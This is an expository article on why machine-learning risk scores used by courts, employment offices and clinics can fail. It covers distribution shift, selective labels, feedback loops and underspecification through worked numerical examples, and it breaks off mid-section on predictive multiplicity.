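# Training-data shift and underspecification in machine-learning systems used for public decisions

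## How a public decision model is built and where it can fail

Public agencies use statistical models to help make decisions about people. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) lists criminal justice, fraud detection, tax audits, child protection, early warnings in schools and sorting job seekers among the uses. The models are usually built with machine learning, in which a computer procedure searches records of past cases for a formula that links what the agency knew about each person to what happened to that person later. The agency then applies the formula to new people.

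A formula can fit old records well and still be wrong about new cases. One reason is that the new cases may differ from the old ones, which researchers call distribution shift. Another is underspecification, where many formulas fit the old records equally well but disagree about new people. Both problems are easier to see by following one tool from start to finish, so this section uses the example of an imaginary county court that wants to know who is likely to miss a hearing.

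### From old records to a decision

The court first has to choose a label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The court could count every missed hearing, or only those after which a judge issued an arrest warrant. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool used in American pretrial courts, takes the narrower option. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that supports the tool, defines failure to appear as a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. But *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, points out that judges can decline to issue a warrant when the person had a good reason, such as illness. A label built on warrants therefore depends on the judge's behaviour as well as the defendant's. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) count this kind of gap,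 between what an agency can measure and what it cares about, among the recurring flaws of predictive decision systems. The imaginary court chooses to count any missed hearing before the case ends.

The model also needs features, which are the facts about each person that the court has on the day of the decision. The PSA's score for missed hearings uses four: a pending charge at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and an older missed hearing. The imaginary court uses similar features.

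Training tries different weights for the features and keeps those whose predictions come closest to the labels. It can only use cases that have labels. A defendant who was jailed until trial had no chance to skip a hearing, so the file doesn't show whether he would have. This problem, known as selective labels, can distort the model's predictions. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of demeanour. Judges may release people who seem responsible, and those people may also be more likely to turn up, but the database doesn't record how anyone seemed. A model trained on released defendants could then underestimate the risk that a jailed defendant with the same paper record would miss a hearing.

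Before training, the court sets aside a random portion of its old cases. After training, it runs the model on them and compares the predictions with the outcomes. This held-out test checks whether the model has merely memorised its training cases.

The model gives each person a score, here a percentage risk of missing a hearing. The court also sets a threshold, the score at which it acts, and chooses 30%. Anyone at or above that gets a recommendation for weekly check-ins with a supervision officer, and a judge accepts or rejects the recommendation. The PSA has a similar last step. Its points convert to a scale from 1 to 6, each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and the judge makes the final decision.

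### One hundred people

Suppose the held-out test covers 100 people and the model gives only three different scores.

| Score | People | Missed a hearing | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 25 | 75 |

A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies. Calibration is perfect here because the numbers are invented. Of the 40 people with a score of 30%, 12 (30%) missed a hearing, and the other rows match too. A real check needs many more people. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

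The threshold produces two kinds of error. At 30%, the court flags 50 people, 30 of whom attended. These are false positives, and because 75 people attended in all, the false positive rate is 30/75, or 40%. Five of the 25 people who missed a hearing scored only 10% and were not flagged, so the false negative rate is 5/25, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 80% lowers the false positive rate to about 3% (2 of 75) but raises the false negative rate to 68% (17 of 25). The table alone can't determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad a needless weekly check-in is compared with a missed hearing. For decisions about whether to release defendants, *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) frames the same trade-off as the share of defendants a rule releases against the share who then fail to appear.

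The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank people, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a random person who missed a hearing has a higher score than a random person who attended, with ties counted as half. The table contains 25 × 75 = 1,875 such pairs. The person who missed the hearing has the higher score in 1,124 of them, and 577 are ties. The AUC is therefore (1,124 + 288.5)/1,875, or about 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

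A model with a good AUC can still be poorly calibrated, and this can greatly change how many people are selected for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two heart-disease models on 2 million British patients. Their AUCs were nearly the same, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, almost twice as many as the 110 selected by QRISK2.

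### The court starts sending text messages

The imaginary tool passes its test and goes into use. A year later, the court begins texting people reminders before their hearings. Among people with a 30% score, missed appearances fall to 15%. The tool still gives them 30% because the pending charge and old missed hearing on their record are unchanged, and none of its features include the reminders. This is a concept shift, in which people with the same features now have a different chance of the outcome.

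Suppose the reminders halve the risk in all three groups, and the next 200 people have the same mix of scores as before. The tool flags 100 of them. Leaving aside any effect of the check-ins, 40 of those 100 would have missed a hearing before the reminders, and only 20 would now. By the court's standard of 30%, the 80 people in the middle group should no longer have check-ins. Yet the AUC falls only from 0.75 to 0.72, because the three groups are still in the right order. A court that monitored only the AUC could easily conclude that the tool was fine.

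A fall by half keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is larger than the effects found in trials. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to receive texts or not. Warrants were issued at the first court date for 9.7% of clients with reminders and 12.1% of those without, a relative fall of about a fifth. In the five earlier trials they tabulate, the estimates range from a 39% reduction to an 8% increase, and only two are statistically significant. Pew's *Investments in Text Reminders Bring State Courts Big Gains* (2026) calls the evidence clear, which slightly overstates these results, though most of the estimates are reductions. For a group at 30%, the Santa Clara effect would lower the true rate to about 24% and the largest effect in the table would lower it to about 18%, so the tool would be wrong in either case,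 but by about twice as much in the second.

How much an intervention changes a group's risk depends on how many people it reaches as well as how well it works. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane et al., 2020) reports a New York City trial in which receiving any text message cut missed appearances by 8 percentage points from 37.9%, but only about 11% of defendants had given a phone number. If the court messaged nobody else, a group with a 30% risk of missing court would move to roughly 29% overall, and the model would not need to be changed. The paper also covers a redesigned summons form, which put the court date at the top and reached everybody. Among people who got one of an officer's last old forms, 47% missed court, and the rate was 6.2 points lower among people who got one of that officer's first new forms. The people who redesign a form are unlikely to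 think of warning whoever maintains the risk score.

### Two features that used to move together

In all the county's records from before the text messages, judges issued a warrant after nearly every missed hearing. The database columns for "missed a hearing in the past two years" and "had a warrant for missing court in the past two years" therefore agree for almost everyone. Training could produce a model that relies on either column, and both models would yield the table above. Which one the court gets may depend on something as minor as the random numbers that start the training procedure.

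Then the county tells judges to stop issuing warrants for a first missed hearing. A woman who missed one hearing last spring now has that hearing on her record but no warrant. The missed-hearings model scores her at 30% and recommends weekly check-ins, while the warrants model scores her at 10% and recommends nothing.

People may miss hearings because of shift work or childcare, in which case her missed hearing is a warning even without a warrant. Or the open warrant itself may keep people away because they expect to be arrested at the courthouse, and without one she is no riskier than anybody else. Both explanations are plausible, and we cannot tell from the old records which is right because they include almost nobody with a missed hearing and no warrant. As D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*,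 the training data do not hold enough information to tell the sound relationship from the spurious one, so the procedure makes an arbitrary choice among models that look equally good.

The new warrant policy changes the population, so shift plays a part here too. But whereas both models overestimate risk in the same way after the text messages start, their predictions conflict after the warrant policy changes, and at least one model is wrong about the woman with the single missed hearing. D'Amour and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that identically trained models should share the same defects when the problem is a structural mismatch between training and use, while underspecified models diverge.

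### Why the held-out test missed both

The held-out cases came from the same records as the training cases. D'Amour and colleagues describe the test as a kind of contract that covers a model's average performance only on future data drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

None of the 100 held-out people received a text message reminder. A larger sample would not have helped, because nobody in it would have received one either. Van Calster and colleagues make a related point about calibration. Comparing the average predicted risk with the overall rate of the outcome can reveal general overestimation, but they consider this check irrelevant on the development data, where the two match anyway. A mismatch shows up at external validation, when someone tests the model on patients from another setting.

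Suppose the twin features disagreed in 20 of 10,000 held-out cases. Even if one model were right about all 20 and the other wrong, their accuracy would differ by 0.2 percentage points, too small a difference to justify choosing one over the other.

Testing a model on cases from a different mix of courts is harder than testing it on a random split, because courts differ in their habits. The PSA's developers built it on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and then, according to APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), validated it on another 500,000 from a different mix of jurisdictions. Such a test still covers courts only as they were when the records were made. The imaginary court could also have run a stress test by giving both models an invented case of a person with a missed hearing and no warrant. It would have learned that the models disagree, but not which one to rely on.

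### What is different about public decisions

Any business that predicts customer behaviour faces these problems, but some features of government make them worse. The most basic is delay in learning outcomes. A New York summons sets a court date 60 to 90 days ahead, so a court can find out within a few months that its scores have gone wrong. If a prison service launches a model in 2026 to predict re-imprisonment within five years, the most recent people with complete labels left prison in 2021, and the service will not have complete outcomes for the first people it scores until 2031.

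Governments also change the populations that their models describe. When a legislature takes a class of minor offences out of the courts, for example, the remaining defendants are a different group. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues add that a new policy can alter how an agency collects and labels its data, and that people targeted by fraud detection adapt to avoid it. They also note that public bodies often have too few technical staff to spot such changes.

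People subject to public decisions cannot go elsewhere when a model misjudges them. A bank that misjudges a borrower loses business if he goes to another bank, which gives it some reason to check its scoring. Courts lack this pressure because a defendant cannot move his case to another county. If the tool overstates his risk, he has to report to a supervision officer every week, and when he attends court, everyone may take that as proof that the supervision worked.

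### Rules that someone wrote by hand

Much government software involves no training. A programmer takes a rule from a statute or manual and codes it, such as a requirement of weekly check-ins for anyone who missed a hearing in the past two years. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues sensibly distinguish these manually encoded systems from the learned models they study. A coded rule can do great damage. It may misstate the law, run on faulty records, or be cruel by design, and a computer can quickly apply it to thousands of people. But it contains no estimate fitted to old cases that could become outdated, and no training procedure selected it from many equally accurate alternatives. If the official who wrote it relied on a belief about defendants that is no longer true, people can read the rule and dispute it.

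A system simple enough to score by hand may still be derived from data rather than written as a rule. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has nine factors, and a clerk could add up the points on paper, but its developers set those points by how strongly each factor was associated with the outcome in past cases. A change in the courts can therefore make the points wrong.

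## Why a model trained on past cases can be wrong about present ones

A change in the courts can make a risk score wrong in several ways, and the chance of noticing or repairing the damage depends on which one has happened. Some notation helps to tell them apart. Let X stand for a person's features and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for someone who has the outcome and Y = 0 for someone who doesn't. The joint distribution, P(X, Y), is how common each combination of features and outcome is. There are two ways to split it:

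P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

In the first split, P(X) is the mix of people, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome among people with the same features, which a risk score estimates. In the second, P(Y) is the base rate, the share of all people who have the outcome, and P(X|Y) is how the features are spread among people with the outcome and among people without it.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | A public-sector cause |
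|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | An agency takes a model built in one region to another with older residents |
| Base-rate shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | An outbreak makes a disease more common at public clinics, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | Possibly nothing | A court starts texting people before their hearings |

The types of shift overlap. When a disease becomes rarer, a patient with a given set of symptoms is less likely to have it, so a base-rate shift changes P(Y|X) too. This change follows a known formula, whereas a concept shift can raise the risk for some people and lower it for others in any pattern. One event can also cause several types of shift. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues list the COVID-19 pandemic among the sudden events that can make a model's predictions less accurate. In an employment office, a pandemic could change both who registers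 and how long someone with a given work history takes to find a job.

### A different mix of people

Suppose an employment office uses a model to predict who will still be out of work in a year. The model is wrong about 10% of people who had a job recently and 30% of people who didn't. In the old records, 80% of people had a recent job, so the overall error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Then the office takes over a poorer district, and only 40% of its clients had a recent job. The overall error is now 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%, although the error rate within each group hasn't changed.

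The office can calculate this before it knows any new outcomes, with a method called importance weighting. Each old case gets a weight equal to how common its features are now, divided by how common they were:

w(X) = P_new(X) / P_old(X)

People with a recent job get a weight of 40/80 = 0.5, and people without one get 60/20 = 3. If the held-out test had 1,000 people, the model was wrong about 80 of the 800 with a recent job and 60 of the 200 without. The weighted number of errors is 80 × 0.5 + 60 × 3 = 220 out of a weighted total of 1,000, which gives the 22%. The office can also use the weights in training, so that mistakes about a group that has become more common count for more.

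Real records have dozens of features, and nobody can count the people with each combination. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues mention one solution, which is to estimate the weights by logistic regression, a simple kind of model that here predicts whether a case is old or new. They also warn that weighting often gives very unstable estimates when the old data are limited and complex. For example, suppose only 20 of the 1,000 old cases had no recent job, so each of them now has a weight of 30. If the model is wrong about 8 of them instead of 6, the estimated overall error rises from 22% to 28%.

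If the old records contained no such people, the weight would be 60/0, which is undefined, so the method could not be used. The model would still score these people, because its formula accepts any features, but the scores would extend a pattern learned entirely from others. Even with plenty of old cases, the 22% is right only if the two error rates are still 10% and 30%. The weights correct for a change in who is in the queue, but not for a change in what happens to people afterwards.

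### A rarer outcome

Now suppose a public clinic trained a model when half of the patients referred to it had a certain infection, and today only one in ten does. A patient gets a score of 0.60. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows what the score should be:

P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)]

The last bracket measures how much more typical these symptoms are of infected patients than of uninfected ones. Under a base-rate shift it stays the same, so only the first bracket needs replacing:

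new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The base rate has fallen from 50% to 10%, so the base-rate odds have fallen from 1 to 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The new odds are therefore 1.5 × 1/9 = 0.167, which is a probability of 0.167/1.167, or about 14%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose 6% of infected patients and 4% of uninfected patients have these symptoms. Among 1,000 patients at the old base rate of 50%, 30 infected and 20 uninfected patients have the symptoms, so 60% of patients with the symptoms are infected. At the new base rate of 10%, 6 infected and 36 uninfected patients have them, so the share falls to 6/42, or 14%.

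Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out which measures of a model stay the same under this kind of change. The false positive rate, the false negative rate and the AUC do, because each is calculated from people with the outcome and people without it as separate groups. The share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome changes. The imaginary court's tool flagged 80% of the people who missed a hearing and 40% of those who attended. At a base rate of 25%, 40% of flagged people went on to miss a hearing. At a base rate of 10%, with the same error rates, 18% would.

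The share of people flagged would also fall, from 50% to 44%. An agency that knows the two error rates can work backwards from the 44% to the new base rate of 10% without waiting for outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan extend the idea to cases where the base rate changes in one demographic group but not in another, so that each group needs a separate correction. If an agency had set its thresholds so that the tool flagged two groups equally often, such a change would generally make the flag rates unequal, although equal error rates would stay equal.

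All of this assumes that infected and uninfected patients each have the same symptoms as before. Asiaee and Aryan think this assumption is most plausible when the change comes from baseline risk or exposure. An outbreak fits that description fairly well, but the court's text messages don't. The messages halved everyone's risk of missing a hearing, so the overall rate fell from 25% to 12.5%. The correction would lower a score of 80% to 63%, but the true risk is 40%. It fails because many high-scoring people now attend, so the people who attend no longer have the same mix of characteristics as before. Estimating the new base rate from the share of people flagged would fail too, because the tool still flags 50% of people and the court would conclude that the base rate hadn't changed.

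### Two worlds with the same files

Monitoring the features of new cases is easy, and a change in them is a warning that something has happened. Seeing no change is much weaker evidence that nothing has happened than it appears to be.

Suppose an employment office's old records show that 40% of former warehouse workers over 50 were still out of work after a year. This January, the same number of them register, with the same ages, qualifications and work histories. If the local economy hasn't changed, 40% will again be out of work next January, but if the district's biggest warehouse has just automated, the figure will be 70%. The office's files are identical in both cases, so any statistical test run on them would give the same result and couldn't detect the change. The office could wait a year for the outcomes, or learn about the automation from another source, such as a newspaper.

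*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers a procedure that receives old cases with outcomes and new cases without them. It constructs two worlds that produce the same data but have opposite outcomes for every new case. Whatever model the procedure returns, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss. This holds even if P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given a case's features, is guaranteed not to have changed. No new case in the construction has exactly the same features as an old one, so the guarantee doesn't tie any new case's outcome to a known one. Exact matches are also rare in practice when enough features are on file.

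The same paper gives two examples that should worry anyone who uses importance weighting by default. In round numbers, the old cases are spread evenly along a single feature that runs from 0 to 100. Everyone has the outcome except people between 70 and 90. The model has to be a single cut-off that flags everyone below it. The best cut-off is 70, which is wrong only about the 10% of people above 90.

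All the new cases are above 90. If the link between feature and outcome is unchanged, the old model is wrong about all of them, and a model trained on reweighted cases is right about all of them. If people above 90 have stopped having the outcome, the reverse is true. The agency has the same files in either case, so it has to choose between the models based on what it believes about people above 90.

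### A guarantee with an unknown term

There is a well-known result on how bad a model's error can get in a new population. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, leaving aside a term for sampling error that shrinks as the agency collects more cases,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the model and ε is its error rate. The divergence, d, measures how much the old and new features differ in the ways that matter to this type of model. Any two models of this type disagree on some share of old cases and some share of new ones, and ½d is the largest difference between those shares for any pair. An agency can approximate d without knowing the outcomes of new cases by training a model to tell old cases from new ones. The more easily that model separates them, the larger the divergence.

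The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error on old cases and error on new cases that any single model of this type could achieve. If λ is large, no such model works well for both populations, so a good fit to the old records is no reason to expect a good fit to the new ones. Calculating λ requires outcomes for the new cases. The two warehouse worlds have the same first two terms and differ only in λ.

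*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that there is no guarantee when the joint error λ is too large. The bound can also be uninformative when old and new cases are alike. If even the best possible model is wrong about 14% of each, λ is 28%, and the bound allows an error of up to 42% for a model whose true error is 14%. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) argues that λ is often very pessimistic because it includes errors from both populations. Its bound replaces λ with the distance between the old and new relationships between features and outcome. That distance is easier to interpret, but an agency without new outcomes can't measure it either.

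In practice, someone has to judge whether one formula could work for both populations. A doctor may have good grounds to say yes for a disease with stable symptoms, but I doubt anybody has good grounds to say it for job seekers before and after a recession.

### People whose outcomes nobody saw

Public bodies can also create a mismatch through their own decisions. The simplest case is selective labels, where the agency's decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded, as with the jailed defendants missing from the imaginary court's training data. Suppose 100 defendants have the same paper record. Judges release the 60 who seem reliable, and 12 of those (20%) miss a hearing. Of the 40 in jail, 18 (45%) would have missed one if released. The true risk for this record is therefore 30%, but a model trained on released defendants will estimate it at 20%. The held-out test can't reveal the error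 because it also contains only released defendants. If a bail reform later leads judges to release all 100, the model will underestimate the risk from the first day, even though no defendant's behaviour has changed.

How serious this is depends on what the judges relied on. If they used only facts in the file, then released and jailed defendants with the same record are alike, and the problem is ordinary covariate shift, which importance weighting can deal with. If they also went by demeanour, P(Y|X) differs between released defendants and defendants in general. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of such unrecorded reasons among the assumptions needed to recover the missing outcomes. Another is overlap, meaning that people with every kind of record had some chance of either decision. If judges never release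 anyone charged with a particular offence, the data contain no post-release outcomes for people charged with it.

The gap affects evaluation as much as training. Banks never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. Liu and colleagues cite research in which testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Some courts have an advantage over banks because they assign cases to judges at random, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that researchers have used this to estimate missing outcomes. Random assignment gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants, and the lenient judges release some people whom the strict ones would have jailed.

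### Old help inside the risk estimate

Even when an agency knows everyone's outcome, its earlier decisions may have affected those outcomes. Suppose that, without a training course, 60% of long-term unemployed people will still be out of work in a year, and that the course cuts this to 30%. The employment office gave the course to 80% of them in the past, so the rate in its records is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. The rate for recent graduates, none of whom took the course, is 45%.

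A model trained on these records scores the graduates at 45% and the long-term unemployed at 36%, and both scores are well calibrated. If the office now gives its courses to the people with the highest scores, they go to the graduates. The long-term unemployed lose their places because the course worked for them and so lowered their score. Without the course, their rate rises to 60%, while the model still scores them at 36%.

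Liu and colleagues' core argument is that a model of P(Y|X) averages over the institution's past practices, so it is fragile when a pilot programme ends or expands, or when a jurisdiction with different services adopts the model. Predicting heart disease, for example, really means predicting it under a particular hospital's tests and medications. They also repeat the term "zombie predictions" for scores that overestimate risk because they do not account for recent reforms. In the job-seeker example, the model instead underestimates risk because the help goes away.

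Their alternative is to predict the outcome a person would have without the intervention, which they write as Y(0). In the example, a model of Y(0) scores the long-term unemployed at 60%, and that score doesn't depend on who received courses in the past. Estimating Y(0) requires a record of who received what, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues say is often missing. As with the jailed defendants, it also requires overlap and no unrecorded reasons for giving people the course.

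Liu and colleagues describe models of Y(0), the outcome without help, as robust to changes in past interventions. That seems right, but these models are robust only to changes in who gets help. If the local labour market collapses, the risk without help changes too, and a model of Y(0) goes out of date like any other.

### Predictions that change later data

Once a model is in use, its scores can change the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper uses D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an institution acts on a model with settings θ. Ordinary training assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

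A numerical version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how retraining affects a risk score. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of borrower would default at the normal interest rate. The bank charges more interest when the score is higher, and every 10 points of score above 50% add 2 points to the true risk. The first model gives a score of 70%, and 74% default. The bank retrains and gets a score of 74%, which leads to 74.8% defaulting. With further retraining, the score and the default rate both settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It would pass any calibration check, even though 5 of the 75 percentage points come from the higher interest rate that the score caused.

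A stable model does not always have the lowest error on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest such error "performatively optimal". Suppose the example also includes safe borrowers, of whom 30% would default at the normal rate, and that low scores reduce their defaults as much as high scores increase defaults among risky borrowers. The optimal model then gives the risky borrowers a score of 83%, and 77% of them default. It gives the safe borrowers a score of 17%, and 23% of them default. These scores are less well calibrated than the stable model's, but their average squared error is slightly lower because the default rates are further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A public lender presumably wants fewer defaults among its risky borrowers, but minimising prediction error would increase them.

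Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. Decisions with a threshold can easily break the second condition. Suppose that a group in the imaginary court has a 30% risk of missing a hearing, and that weekly check-ins lower it to 20%. The model predicts 30%, which is above the threshold, so the court orders check-ins and the rate falls to 20%. The retrained model predicts 20%, which is below the threshold, so the court stops the check-ins and the rate returns to 30%. The next model brings the check-ins back, and the cycle could repeat forever, even if the court retrains every year. The theory also assumes that the same model would always produce the same data, which leaves out recessions, new laws and other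 changes an agency doesn't control.

The score changes what people do in lending, but in policing it can change what gets recorded even if behaviour stays the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two areas and one officer. The police records are represented by an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area with that colour. If he discovers a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour.

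If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so the officer could easily end up spending nine days in ten in one of two identical areas. If the rates are instead 10% and 11%, the patrols end up entirely in the second area with probability 1, although dividing them in proportion to crime would send 48% to the first.

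This proof applies to a very simple model, in which past counts determine where the officer goes and patrols don't deter anyone. Ensign and colleagues also cite a simulation by Lum and Isaac that is closer to real policing, in which the PredPol software's predictions of drug crime in Oakland drifted well away from the estimated true rates.

The result also depends on where the records come from. Residents report some crimes themselves, whether or not an officer is nearby, and Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the feedback without removing it. Under their formula, with rates of 10% and 11% and equal weight on reports and patrol discoveries, the first area gets 46% of patrols, close to the correct 48%. If reports have a tenth of the total weight, it gets 38%, and if they have a hundredth, it gets 9%. The danger should therefore be much greater for drug offences, which residents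 seldom report, than for burglary. Even the 46% figure holds only if people in both areas report crime in proportion to how much occurs.

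## Why equally accurate models can disagree about a person

The imaginary court's records could have produced a model that relies on missed hearings or one that relies on warrants, and both would have scored the same on the held-out test. The data hadn't shifted when the court trained its model, so shift can't explain which of the two it got.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar average error on the training population. For a model f, that error is

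R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction and E is the average over people from the training population P. The models with close to the lowest error form a set, F\*. The procedure returns one member of F\*, and something irrelevant to the decision, such as the random numbers that start the training, may determine which one. The paper compares this to a system with more unknowns than equations. If the only information is that x + y = 10, a computer can return x = 4 and y = 6, but it has no evidence that x is 4.

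A closely related idea is the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, write it as

R(H, ε, S) = {h in H : L_S(h) ≤ L_S(h_S) + ε}

Here H is a class of models, such as all scoring systems with whole-number points, and S is a dataset. L_S(h) is the share of cases in S that model h gets wrong, h_S is the model in H with the smallest share, and ε is a margin the analyst chooses. If the best scoring system gets 30% of cases wrong and ε is 1 percentage point, the set contains every scoring system that gets at most 31% wrong.

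The Rashomon set includes models that an agency's own training procedure would never return. Even if the agency's fitting method has no random element and produces the same model every time, thousands of other models may fit its records equally well. A defendant could reasonably ask why the court uses that model rather than one of the others.

### Shared defects and scattered ones

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the model that scores best on the old records has to rely on something that won't hold in use. They cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, and their judgement may have used information that isn't in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would have done worse on the held-out test. Every well-trained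 model will therefore use the ink and have the same problem in a clinic where the software examines the photograph before a doctor marks the lesion.

A failure is underspecified when a sound model does as well on the held-out test as any other model, but the records give no reason to choose it over the others. The court's two models are an example, because its old files included almost nobody who had missed a hearing but had no warrant.

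An agency can tell the two kinds of failure apart by training the same model several times, changing only the random numbers, and giving every copy the same stress test. Suppose five copies each have an error of 14% on the held-out test. If all five have errors of 21% to 23% in a new district, they share a defect or the new district's cases are harder to predict. If their errors are 13%, 15%, 20%, 26% and 33%, the training procedure is underspecified in a way that affects the new district. Both failures can also occur together, in which case the errors are all higher and far apart.

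Some spread in the models' stress-test results is always likely, so D'Amour and colleagues check whether it is large compared with the spread on the held-out test, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the models. They also check whether the models that do slightly better on the held-out test do better on the stress test too. If so, the models were not equally accurate to begin with, and the agency could have used the held-out test to choose between them.

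In their stress tests, an analyst can compare results across subgroups, use data from a changed population, or alter one detail of a case and see whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't. In each test, a wide spread among the copies is good evidence of underspecification. A narrow spread is only weak evidence against it, because changing the random numbers produces only some of the models in F\*, and the copies may all be similar.

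### An epidemic with two explanations

An epidemic forecast shows how underspecification can cause trouble when nothing else is wrong. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an outbreak with the SIR model, a standard model that divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The forecaster uses the same equations that generated the data, and only has to estimate two numbers. One is the transmission rate β, which is how many people an infected person infects per day while everyone else is susceptible. The other is D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

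dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

which is new infections minus recoveries. At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the right-hand side becomes (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and this rate is all that the early case counts can reveal.

Early in an outbreak, infections from a disease with a transmission rate of 0.30 a day and an infectious period of 10 days grow at a rate of 0.30 − 1/10 = 0.20 a day. Infections from a disease with a transmission rate of 0.45 a day and an infectious period of 4 days grow at the same rate, because 0.45 − 1/4 = 0.20. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days, so no amount of early case data can distinguish the two diseases.

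| | 10-day disease | 4-day disease |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate (β) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Early growth per day (β − 1/D) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reproduction number (βD) | 3 | 1.8 |
| Share of people infected at the peak | 30% | 12% |
| Share of people ever infected | 94% | 73% |

The reproduction number, R₀, is how many people one infected person infects at the start of the outbreak. It determines z, the final share infected. Dividing the equation for S by the equation for R shows that the susceptible share falls as e^(−R₀ × recovered share). When the epidemic is over, everyone who was infected has recovered, so the share who escaped infection is 1 − z = e^(−R₀z). Solving for z gives 94% for R₀ = 3 and 73% for R₀ = 1.8.

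Suppose a district of 100,000 people is planning its hospital beds, and 1% of infected people need one. Over the whole epidemic, the hospital would admit about 940 patients with the 10-day disease or about 730 with the 4-day disease. If patients occupy a bed for as long as they are infectious, the hospital needs 300 beds at the peak for the 10-day disease and about 120 for the 4-day disease. If the length of stay is the same for both, the gap is smaller, because peak admissions are about 41 a day for the 10-day disease and 32 for the 4-day disease. A hospital that relied on the 4-day forecast because it fitted the case counts perfectly, and so prepared 120 beds, could be 180 beds short at the peak.

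The forecasts differ even more about what a policy would do. If the government halves contact between people, the transmission rate of the 10-day disease falls to 0.15. Its growth rate is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the epidemic keeps growing, but more slowly. The transmission rate of the 4-day disease falls to 0.225. Its growth rate is 0.225 − 0.25 = −0.025, so the epidemic shrinks. Two models that fit the past identically therefore predict opposite outcomes for the same measure.

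In the simulation, the forecast depends on the value of D at which the computer begins its search. D'Amour and colleagues point out that epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence. Studies of how the virus behaves in patients help to estimate D, and surveys of who meets whom help to estimate β. Later case counts would also help, but hospitals need to know how many beds to prepare before the peak.

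### Counting the people affected

If several models are equally accurate, an agency needs to know how many people's predictions depend on which one it picks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of this. Both compare a baseline model h₀, the one the agency would normally use, with every other model in the Rashomon set.

Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of the other models gives a different prediction:

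ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the agency replaced its model with a single other one:

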